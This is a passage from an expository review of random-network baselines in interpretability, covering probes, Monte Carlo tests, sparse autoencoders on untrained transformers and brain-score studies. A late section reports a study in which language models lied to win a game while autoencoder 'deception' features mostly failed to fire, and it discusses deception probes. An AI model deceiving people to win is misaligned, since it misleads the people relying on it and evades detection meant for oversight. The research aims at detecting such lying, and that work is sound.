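| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. Without context, the probe cannot distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, whereas the random tag for "love" is always the same. The real tags still have a shorter code than the random ones, probably because similar words tend to share a real tag, so the probe needs fewer examples to learn the pattern.

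The other method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to encode the labels. It gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones at layer 1. Zhang and Bowman had widened the gap between trained and untrained networks by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang had raised selectivity by making the probe smaller. Voita and Titov regard both as indirect ways of measuring effort. When a probe does well on both the trained and untrained networks, code length could replace accuracy as the score, though it does not replace the untrained network as a baseline.

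### What the dead salmon has in common with a random network

The 2009 salmon study by Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford was about a simpler error, failing to correct for multiple tests. A brain scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis ran a separate test on each. If 10,000 such tests are run on pure noise with a 5% threshold, about 500 will be positive. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.000005 in this example and removes almost all the false positives.

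*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this error in a BERT model with random weights. It averages the activations over each of 300 film-review sentences and finds the main directions along which these averages vary at each layer. It then tests every direction for a correlation with sentiment. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately does not correct for multiple tests, and says that doing so would probably remove these results.

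The salmon, however, is an imperfect analogy for the harder cases. Unlike a dead brain, which holds no information about the photographs, a random network's activations hold information about the words in its input. A probe that detects "terrible" and "wonderful" in those activations has found a real pattern, and no correction for multiple tests should remove it. It therefore makes more sense to compare a probe's score on a trained network with scores on random networks than with chance.

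### The Monte Carlo test

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score. They then randomise the network B times, train a new probe on each copy, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

The null scores come from the random copies. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real network as one of the draws. If training made no difference, the real network's score would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 scores. A p-value at or below 0.05 would then occur at most 5% of the time, for any B.

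With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network passes the 0.05 threshold only if it beats all 20 copies. If one copy matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the trained network can pass even if four copies match or beat it, since 5/101 is about 0.0495.

Testing several layers raises the chance of a false positive, as testing many voxels did in the dead salmon fMRI study. A Bonferroni correction over the 12 layers of BERT-base would require p ≤ 0.05/12 for each layer, which needs at least 239 random copies.

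The p-value also depends only on the ranking, so a trained network that barely beats every copy gets the same p-value as one that beats them all by 30 points. The paper therefore reports effect sizes too. For the location task, these are Z-scores, calculated as the trained score minus the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and location

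The appendix applies the test to three tasks, each with B = 100 and ten-fold cross-validation, in which every example serves as test data once.

| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Location of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-base | Pythia-160m |
| Data | 1,000 film-review sentences | 500 sentences | Place names with coordinates |
| What the probe reads | Average over the sentence | Each token | Average over the name's tokens |
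| What is random | The whole network | The whole network | All layers, with trained embeddings kept |
| Trained layers above the random copies | None | Middle layers only | Final layers |

On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers without reaching significance. The setup favours the random network because reviewers often state their opinion in common words that recur across reviews, and averaging the activations over a sentence preserves word counts well. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained networks fall far behind when the probe has little data, but their probes had to tag every word, including rare ones.

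All the layers looked informative about parts of speech when the baseline was a majority guess. When the baseline was random copies of the same architecture, only the middle layers stayed above the null, and the effects were much smaller. This supports the view that training contributes something in those layers. Earlier work had also found that parts of speech are easiest to read from BERT's middle layers.

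The location task repeats an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who asked whether language models contain a map of the world. A linear probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The probe's score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

R² was already about 0.45 at the token embeddings, before the first layer, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. One likely reason is that pieces of names such as "San" and "-ville" are more common in some regions than in others. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the trained network's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of its random copies.

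The improvement was modest despite the large Z-score. The random copies all shared the same embeddings, so their scores probably varied very little, and a small difference can then amount to many standard deviations. The 0.45 is not evidence that a random network represents geography, because the embeddings were trained and the experiment isolates only what the layers add.

### Why a failed test does not show that the information is absent

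The probe predicted sentiment from BERT's activations, but it failed the test because sentiment could be predicted about as well from random copies of BERT. This failure doesn't show that BERT does not represent sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly points out that the layers that fail the part-of-speech test still contain information about the tags, much of which a linear probe can already read from the token embeddings.

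Probes can also score equally on trained and untrained networks for different reasons. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, probes identified neighbouring words less accurately from trained networks than from random ones, but predicted grammar more accurately. A trained network might likewise discard some of the individual words in a review and keep a summary of its tone. A probe could then reach the same accuracy on both networks by using the summary in one and the words in the other, even though training had changed how the network represents sentiment.

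A small sample can also hide a trained network's real advantage over an untrained one. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an advantage of a point or two is hard to detect. If the words alone allow nearly perfect accuracy, there is almost no room for an advantage.

For a useful contrast, the paper suggests a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens. Balanced statements about cities and countries, like the four about Paris and Tokyo, provide such a task, so a trained network has plenty of room to do better than an untrained one.

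### Tracking concepts through training

Pythia's developers released many checkpoints from different stages of training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 of these checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. A network at step 1 has had a single update, so it is close to untrained. The 12 probing tasks covered word statistics, grammar and meaning, and each had a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang.

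Scores on the real tasks generally rose during training, while scores on the control tasks, which involve memorising a random label for each word, hardly changed. For many tasks, subtracting the control score therefore only moved the whole curve up or down. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, rose because the real score rose, which is the same evidence that a comparison with an untrained network would use.

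Selectivity was misleading as an absolute number. It was negative at every checkpoint for two tasks: predicting the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and predicting the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. This was because memorising a label for each word was easier for the probe than recovering the real one. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models learned.

The opposite happened with statistics about words and word sequences. The training and test sets shared no words or sequences, so memorised labels did not help on the test set and the control R² was negative. Subtracting it gave a selectivity higher than the real score, and on some tasks higher than 1. A control task that gave each statement in a truth dataset its own random label would have a similar weakness. If no statement appears in both the training and test sets, any probe should score about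 0.5 on the control, however much it can memorise.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that training was acting on each concept. At each checkpoint, they computed the gradients of the prediction error, which show how small changes in the activations would affect that error. They measured how strongly these gradients concentrated along the probe's directions and subtracted the same quantity for the control probe. In the larger model, 59% of the differences were positive in the first 32 steps and 90% from step 64 onwards.

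The first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity on 11 of the 12 tasks in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This fits the idea that learning to predict text creates the structure that the probes find. But using the highest peak instead of the first reduces the counts to 8 and 7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also gives no evidence that the model relies on the concept.

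Another probe on the 410-million-parameter model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In every sentence, at least one noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Always guessing the more common answer gave an accuracy of 0.669, and the probe reached 0.93 after about 1,000 training steps. A rule that used only the last word before the verb reached 0.847, so that word alone accounts for about two-thirds of the probe's apparent improvement over guessing. The rule may work partly because the last word is often the misleading noun, so that a singular noun there signals a plural verb.

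## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't require a researcher to choose a concept and label examples of it. It splits activations into thousands of features, and a language model names each one, for example "deception and betrayal". Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on random transformers and found that the names often scored about as well as names for features from trained models.

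### From activations to named features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer using a few features at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version. For each activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one number per feature, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

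‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reproduce h exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ. The third direction alone also reproduces h exactly, with strength 2 and a penalty of only 2λ, so training favours it. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

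To name a feature, the researcher shows a language model texts that strongly activate it, with the activating tokens marked, and asks what they have in common. The researcher then tests the name by prompting a judge model. In detection scoring, the judge sees the name and some new texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced both tests as less compute-intensive alternatives to predicting the exact strength of every activation.

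These scores depend on the mix of test texts. Karvonen and colleagues use ten random texts and four that activate the feature. If none of the random texts activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. AUROC, which Heap and colleagues report, doesn't have this problem. But neither score measures how much computation a feature requires, so a feature that responds only to the word "record" can score well because it is easy to name and predict.

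### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model at step 0, before any training, with two versions with matched Gaussian weights (one of which kept the trained embeddings), and with their control, in which a token's vector changes at every occurrence. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions (262,144 for the largest model), and 32 features could be active at once. They used Llama-3.1-70B to name and score 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder.

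For Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection results were similar. The autoencoders reconstructed activations from the random networks much more accurately than those from the control. The results changed little when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data on two of the models or varied the dictionary size on another.

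The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Naming scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger dictionaries allow more specific features. The dictionary for the 70-million-parameter model has 32,768 features, fewer than one for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the one for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has several per token. However, one of their experiments counts against this explanation. On Pythia-1b, a dictionary of only 4,096 features reconstructed activations much less well than a larger one but got similar naming scores.

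### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected features from random networks to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. Let π_v be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v, in the texts that activate it most. The token entropy is

H = −Σ π_v log π_v

If all the activation falls on one token, H is 0. If it spreads evenly over four tokens, H is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Heap and colleagues list only values below 1 for individual features, even for features that respond to many tokens, so they presumably rescaled the measure.

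In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, which fits the idea that later layers respond to more than the current word. In the random networks it stayed low. These are some of the listed features from Pythia-6.9b, where "random" means random layers with trained embeddings:

| Network and layer | What activates the feature | Name, shortened | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
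| Random, 16 | "record" | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, 12 | "hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Trained, 20 | Parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie | Parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained, 28 | Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Control, 0 | Assorted words | Various tokens without a clear pattern | 0.562 | 0.497 |

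The name of the "hand" feature overstates what the feature does. Three of its five example texts contain the phrase "on the other hand", which has nothing to do with body parts, but the name still scores 0.917 because it helps the judge find the right word. Conversely, all five examples for the Procter & Gamble feature concern the company, but the name doesn't reflect this and scores only 0.713. Averaging such scores can therefore make a random network look richer than it is and a trained one look poorer.

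High entropy alone doesn't identify a learned feature, because the control's features also respond to many tokens. The trained model differed in having some features, such as the one for surnames, with both high entropy and a good naming score. In the random networks, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks yield interpretable features. The first is that language is sparse, because any text uses only a few of the possible words and concepts, and random layers preserve this sparsity. The second is that the random layers themselves make activations sparser.

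Simple algebra supports the first explanation. Let z be a long list of source values, most of them zero, and let D be a matrix that squeezes them into a shorter activation vector h = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

The multiplication changes only the directions of the sources. The same few sources are still active by the same amounts, so an autoencoder that could find them before the multiplication can generally still find them afterwards.

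Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues built a toy model. They generated data from 512 sources in 256 dimensions, with about five sources active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance through a small random network with two layers. On the inputs, autoencoders needed much less feature activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally well. On the outputs, the difference was much smaller, because the network produced fairly sparse output from either input. Real word vectors and their matching noise also both became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. These results support the second explanation, though they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

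The input probably matters more than the layers in making features easy to name. The control's activations also pass through many layers, which could make them sparser, but its features were almost impossible to name because no token had a fixed vector. This evidence is indirect, since the control's layers were trained. But it fits the algebra of untrained transformers, which predicts that a token's own embedding remains a large part of its activation, so an autoencoder can do well by giving each common token its own feature.

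### Studies in which random networks did worse

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already run this comparison on a one-layer transformer. Many features from the random version responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The researchers could not interpret the others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the data. The trained and random networks also had clearly different naming scores. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own main result to model size, since their smallest random models also had relatively low scores.

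The difference was larger in board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) studied models trained only on written records of chess and Othello games. Autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a concept like "serendipitous" is rare in language, so sparsity corresponds to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

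How the studies measured success may matter as much. The positions of the pieces are known exactly, so researchers can check features against the board instead of asking a language model to label them. The position also depends on the whole sequence of moves. A feature for the latest move is easy to get from a random network, but it gives little information about the rest of the board.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts directly in the raw dimensions of the activations, and found a clear gap between trained and random networks for language models too. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for their random versions. An unsupervised search of 200 candidates in each random model found only one feature in total, which was in Mistral 7B and responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Random embeddings give related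 words unrelated vectors, so there is little to group them by. Random networks seem to do well on features that a single token can define, and badly on features that must cover several related words or combine information from several tokens.

### Tests from 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether autoencoders that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group shrank sharply and most features were unstable, although the features' names could still score highly.

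That result is surprising if random networks mostly yield features for single tokens, since those should be easy to find again in another run. One possible reason is that these autoencoders had 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run may have covered different tokens or grouped them differently. Unstable features can still be meaningful. In the trained GPT-2, unstable features from different runs spanned much the same directions but divided them up differently.

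Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the names of these features averaged 0.88 accuracy, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. They conclude that naming scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

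Even under this restriction, training could move each feature a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is close to perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder, which largely determines the texts that activate each feature, at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Their experiment also differs from that of Heap and colleagues in what it tests, because they used a trained language model throughout.

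*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. TAPAScore, a newer measure, fell almost to zero in both random conditions, while two existing measures of whether a feature responds to a single concept barely changed. Scores for feature names vary with the texts, the choice of examples and the model that writes the names. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that such choices affect the scores more than the type of autoencoder does, so comparisons between trained and random networks need to hold them fixed.

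### A feature named "deception"

One feature from the trained Pythia-6.9b is labeled as responding to words with a strong or violent connotation, and the label scores 0.841. Most of the example texts contain "slaughtered", but one is about Slaughtneil, a Gaelic sports club, so the feature apparently responds to a string of letters the two words share. A feature labeled as deception could likewise respond to a few words such as "lie" and "fraud", and a random network could have features for those words that score equally well.

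Even a feature that responds to the topic of deception across many wordings may not detect lying. The naming procedure uses ordinary text, where the passages that activate such a feature are likely to be about deception. These could include an honest news report on a fraud. A player's false statement about their role in a game, however, may not contain any words associated with lying.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested this with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. In a game where models lied to win, features with automatically generated names such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most deceptive examples. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The names may accurately describe which web texts activate these features but still be poor indicators of when a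 model lies.

The activations may still contain information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma-2-27B's activations and on sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. On most datasets, the probes trained on features did about as well as those trained on activations, or slightly worse. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the information the probes used, but a probe trained on labelled examples of lies can combine many features and doesn't depend on any of their names.

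## Brain studies in which untrained networks rival trained ones

Neuroscientists also fit linear readouts to a network's activations, but to predict recorded brain activity instead of a label such as "honest". In several studies, untrained networks predicted brain activity nearly as well as trained ones, and in a few they did better. Later work traced some of these results to simple properties, such as the number of words in a sentence or the contrast of an image.

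### How to compute a brain score

A participant reads or listens to a text while researchers record their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI), the method behind the 2009 salmon study, tracks blood oxygenation in thousands of small volumes called voxels, often with one scan every two seconds. Electrocorticography uses electrodes that touch the surface of the brain. The researchers then run the same text through a language model and match its activations to the recordings. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, use ridge regression, which chooses a list of weights β for each voxel that minimises

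Σ (y_t − β·x_t)² + λ‖β‖²

Here y_t is the voxel's activity at time t, and x_t is the network's activation vector for that moment. This is a linear probe with a continuous target and the usual L2 penalty.

The brain score measures how well the fitted weights predict recordings held out of the fit. Pasquiou and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use R², the measure from the test on place names in Pythia. If the fitted model's average squared error is 0.97 and that of always predicting the training average is 1.00, R² is 0.03. A trained language model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a similar average R², 0.034, on the paper's main dataset.

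Scores are this low partly because brain recordings are noisy, and no model can predict noise. Researchers therefore often divide a score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score. One way to estimate it is to predict one participant's recordings from those of the others. *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best models routinely exceed such ceilings, probably because predicting one noisy recording from other noisy recordings gives too low an estimate. A claim that a model explains 100% of the explainable activity therefore depends heavily on the ceiling.

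### Comparing patterns without fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without regression. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher measures how different the network's two activation patterns are, usually as 1 minus their correlation. The researcher then does the same with the brain's patterns and checks whether the two sets of differences rank the pairs in a similar order.

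Suppose the network's differences are 0.2 between a cat and a dog, 0.7 between a cat and a car, and 0.9 between a dog and a car, while the brain's are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Only the third values match, but the pairs fall in the same order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. With 92 images, there are 4,186 pairs to rank.

Regression can give useful activations large weights and irrelevant ones weights near zero, whereas similarity analysis uses the activations without reweighting them. One large component can therefore dominate the table of similarities even if it has little to do with what the stimuli show. This difference later determined whether an untrained network beat a trained one.

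### Two readings of a tie

The best-known result for language comes from Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who scored 43 language models on three datasets in 2021.

| Dataset | Recording | Material | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | 168 short written passages, in two experiments | 9 and 6 |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain | 52 separate sentences of eight words | 5 |
| Blank | fMRI | 8 spoken stories | 5 |

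GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the explainable activity. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, and architectures that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards too. This suggested that the human cortex might also start with enough structure to learn language relatively quickly.

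An untrained network may rival a trained one because its architecture supplies structure that the brain also has, leaving little for training to add. Or the measure may give high scores for something so simple that almost any network carries it, such as sentence length. The scores would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to find out what the untrained network contributes to tell them apart.

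Untrained models scored lower than trained ones in these studies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Pasquiou and colleagues report that training raised the scores in Schrimpf's study by about 50% on average, which would put the untrained models' scores at about two-thirds of the trained models'. AlKhamissi and colleagues, citing both Schrimpf's study and Pasquiou's, say that untrained models are about half as brain-like as trained ones.

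### Repeated words

Schrimpf's models differed in size, vocabulary and training data, and none of the datasets had more than nine participants. To make a fairer comparison, Pasquiou and colleagues trained their own small models with a shared vocabulary and compared each with its untrained version. They used fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to a 15,435-word audiobook of *The Little Prince*.

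The study also included a baseline with almost no architecture, which gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random vector. In the most responsive quarter of the voxels, this baseline's predictions correlated with the recordings at about 0.063 on average. An untrained LSTM did equally well. Untrained four-layer transformers did worse, by 0.007 for BERT and 0.016 for GPT-2, and adding layers to an untrained GPT-2 lowered its score.

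Random word vectors encode when a word recurs, even though they contain no grammar or meaning. If the brain responds similarly to "prince" each time, a regression can learn that response from some chapters and predict it in others. Pasquiou and colleagues conclude that these repetitions explain the untrained models' scores, and that the LSTM beats the transformers because context changes its word vectors less. The random layers made the word vectors slightly less useful than they were on their own. This is strong evidence, at least for these recordings, against the idea that a transformer's architecture is itself brain-like.

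Training improved the brain scores of all the architectures in much the same regions. It helped the transformers most, and they overtook the other models. More layers also helped once the models were trained, with four-layer GPT-2 scoring 0.02 higher than the one-layer version. However, models with lower prediction error on text did not reliably have higher brain scores.

### Tokenisation and attention

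AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute more to the architecture. They built up an untrained transformer block one component at a time and measured its brain score at each step. They selected the 4,096 units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to strings of non-words, rather than reading one layer. Neuroscientists use a similar test to locate a person's language areas.

The vector for the last token had a score near zero, even after passing through a small neural network. Adding attention raised the score sharply, and more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own weights) raised it further. A tokeniser that splits rare words into several pieces also gave a higher score than one that keeps every word whole, presumably because the number of pieces reflects how common a word is, and people's responses to a word depend on its frequency.

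The final design, called SUMA, is a single block of random attention applied twice. The table shows scores for SUMA and three language models, with the trained version first and the untrained version second.

| Model | Pereira | 1,000 varied sentences | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.24 |
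| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| SUMA | – / 0.43 | – / 0.19 | – / 0.32 |

Averaged across five datasets, the untrained network SUMA scores higher than every trained model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, and LLaMA-2-7B scores higher without training than with it. But three of the five datasets guided SUMA's design, so its scores on those are partly a result of selection. Results on the two held-out datasets were mixed. SUMA came first on recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, but on 1,000 varied sentences it scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 to 0.37 for the trained models.

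When AlKhamissi and colleagues replaced attention with a plain average over the tokens, the model scored about the same, which casts doubt on how much attention itself contributes. Averaged token embeddings amount to word counts, so much of the untrained score could come from those counts. Similarly, untrained models still scored highly on the Fedorenko dataset when they received a random sequence of tokens of the same length instead of the sentence the participant had read.

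### How an untrained network encodes sentence length

Feghhi and colleagues tested the simpler interpretation. For the Pereira data, they described each sentence by its number of words and its position in the passage (first, second, third or fourth). This description takes five numbers, whereas a layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 activations. They then measured how much of an untrained GPT2-XL's brain score these five numbers could explain.

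In both experiments, the five numbers alone predicted the recordings better than the untrained network did, and adding the network to them made the average prediction slightly worse. To allow for differences between voxels, Feghhi and colleagues also chose the best combination of features for each one and calculated

share explained = 1 − (R² of simple features and network together − R² of simple features alone) / R² of the network alone

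The share is 100% if adding the network to the simple features does not improve prediction, and 0% if the simple features account for none of the network's contribution. For untrained GPT2-XL, it was 98.4% in the first experiment and 100% in the second. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network did not significantly improve prediction for any voxel.

It isn't obvious how a random network comes to represent sentence length. The cause is the positive average output that pushes all activations in an untrained transformer in a common direction. In GPT2-XL, this comes from a function called GELU, which turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, for example, so two inputs that average zero become two outputs that average 0.34. In an untrained network, the inputs to GELU are roughly normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviation is 1, the average output is

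1 / (2√π) ≈ 0.28

This positive average is the same for every token, and the network's random weights turn it into a fixed vector m that they add to each token's activation. Feghhi and colleagues then sum the activations of all n tokens in a sentence, which gives

sum = n × m + (the sum of what is specific to each token)

A readout along m therefore rises with n. If m has length 1, the shared part contributes 10 for a ten-token sentence and 20 for a twenty-token one. The token-specific parts partly cancel, so they add noise to this count, but it can still be read out.

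An untrained GPT-2 also encodes sentence position. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Without training these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The model received each sentence together with the earlier sentences of its passage, so the second sentences, for example, occupied similar positions and their sums contained many of the same position vectors.

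Both properties plausibly affect the recordings for reasons unrelated to how the brain processes language. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, so participants read more words when the sentence was longer. Feghhi and colleagues also cite a study of people listening to stories, in which the fMRI signal ramped up at the start as an artefact.

Averaging the activations instead of summing them would remove the factor n from the shared part, leaving m for every sentence. GPT-2's averaged activations would still contain some information about length, because the average of the first ten position vectors differs from the average of the first twenty. Both effects can occur without training, so both could also affect a probe on chat transcripts if deceptive replies tend to be longer than honest ones.

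### How much training added

Feghhi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the trained GPT2-XL, adding more complex features one step at a time. The table shows how much of the trained network's predictive power each set of features explained.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
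| Plus the sense in which each word is used | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Length and position no longer explain the whole score, so training did add something that predicts brain activity. Most of what it added is context-free information about which words are similar. Processing words in context, which is what makes language models impressive, explains only a small part of the score.

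This method can also underestimate a network. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that noise and small samples may bias it against regressions with many features. They also acknowledge that they did not test datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger.

AlKhamissi and colleagues dispute the result about length and position. They repeated the control experiments on the Pereira data and found that the two properties predicted only a small portion of what their models predicted. The two findings may be compatible, because Feghhi and colleagues explained the score of untrained GPT2-XL, which in AlKhamissi's tests is only 0.15 on this dataset, compared with 0.43 for SUMA. SUMA must therefore pick up something else, and its good results with plain averaging suggest that this is the choice of words. The passages in each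 Pereira experiment cover 24 topics, with three or four passages each, so a network that only records words could still recognise a topic it had met in the training data. That would be less trivial than sentence length, but it still wouldn't show that random attention processes language the way a brain does.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

The choice of held-out data can inflate a brain score even more than sentence length does. Earlier studies of the Pereira data used shuffled splits, which assign each sentence to the training or test set at random, so the test set may contain the second sentence of a passage while the training set contains the first and third. Because the fMRI signal changes slowly, scans taken close together look alike whatever the participant is reading. A contiguous split avoids this problem by keeping each passage in one set.

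To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that knows nothing about the text. It gives every sentence a vector that overlaps with those of its neighbours in the same passage and with no others. For a passage of three sentences, the vectors might be

(1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 1)

with zeros in all the places that belong to other passages. If the second sentence is in the test set, its overlap with the other two leads the regression to predict something between their recorded responses. If the whole passage is in the test set, its places contain only zeros during training. The regression then gives them no weight and can predict nothing better than the average.

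With shuffled splits, this model beat trained GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments and explained 81.5% and 62.7% of what GPT2-XL predicted. On the Blank stories, its R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's predictions on those stories were no better than chance.

The type of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most brain-like. Shuffled splits favoured the early and late layers, whereas contiguous splits favoured the middle ones. The two sets of scores were negatively correlated across layers (−0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second), so a researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layers would have picked the wrong ones.

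The electrode recordings were less sensitive to the split, possibly because they change faster. On those recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for all of the untrained GPT2-XL's score and 81.6% of the trained model's.

### Untrained networks and visual cortex

Vision studies have produced even more striking results in favour of untrained networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) used similarity analysis to compare image networks with fMRI recordings from 15 adults who viewed 92 images. They looked at the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. Their networks were AlexNet, an image classifier, and a modified version of it from a system called DeepCluster.

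The modified network with random weights matched IT better overall than the trained standard AlexNet, but the two networks differ in both architecture and training. When Truzzi and Cusack compared each architecture with its own untrained version, training improved the match for the standard AlexNet in every layer but the first. Training worsened the match for the modified version, whether it learned with or without labels. No network, trained or random, reached the noise ceiling.

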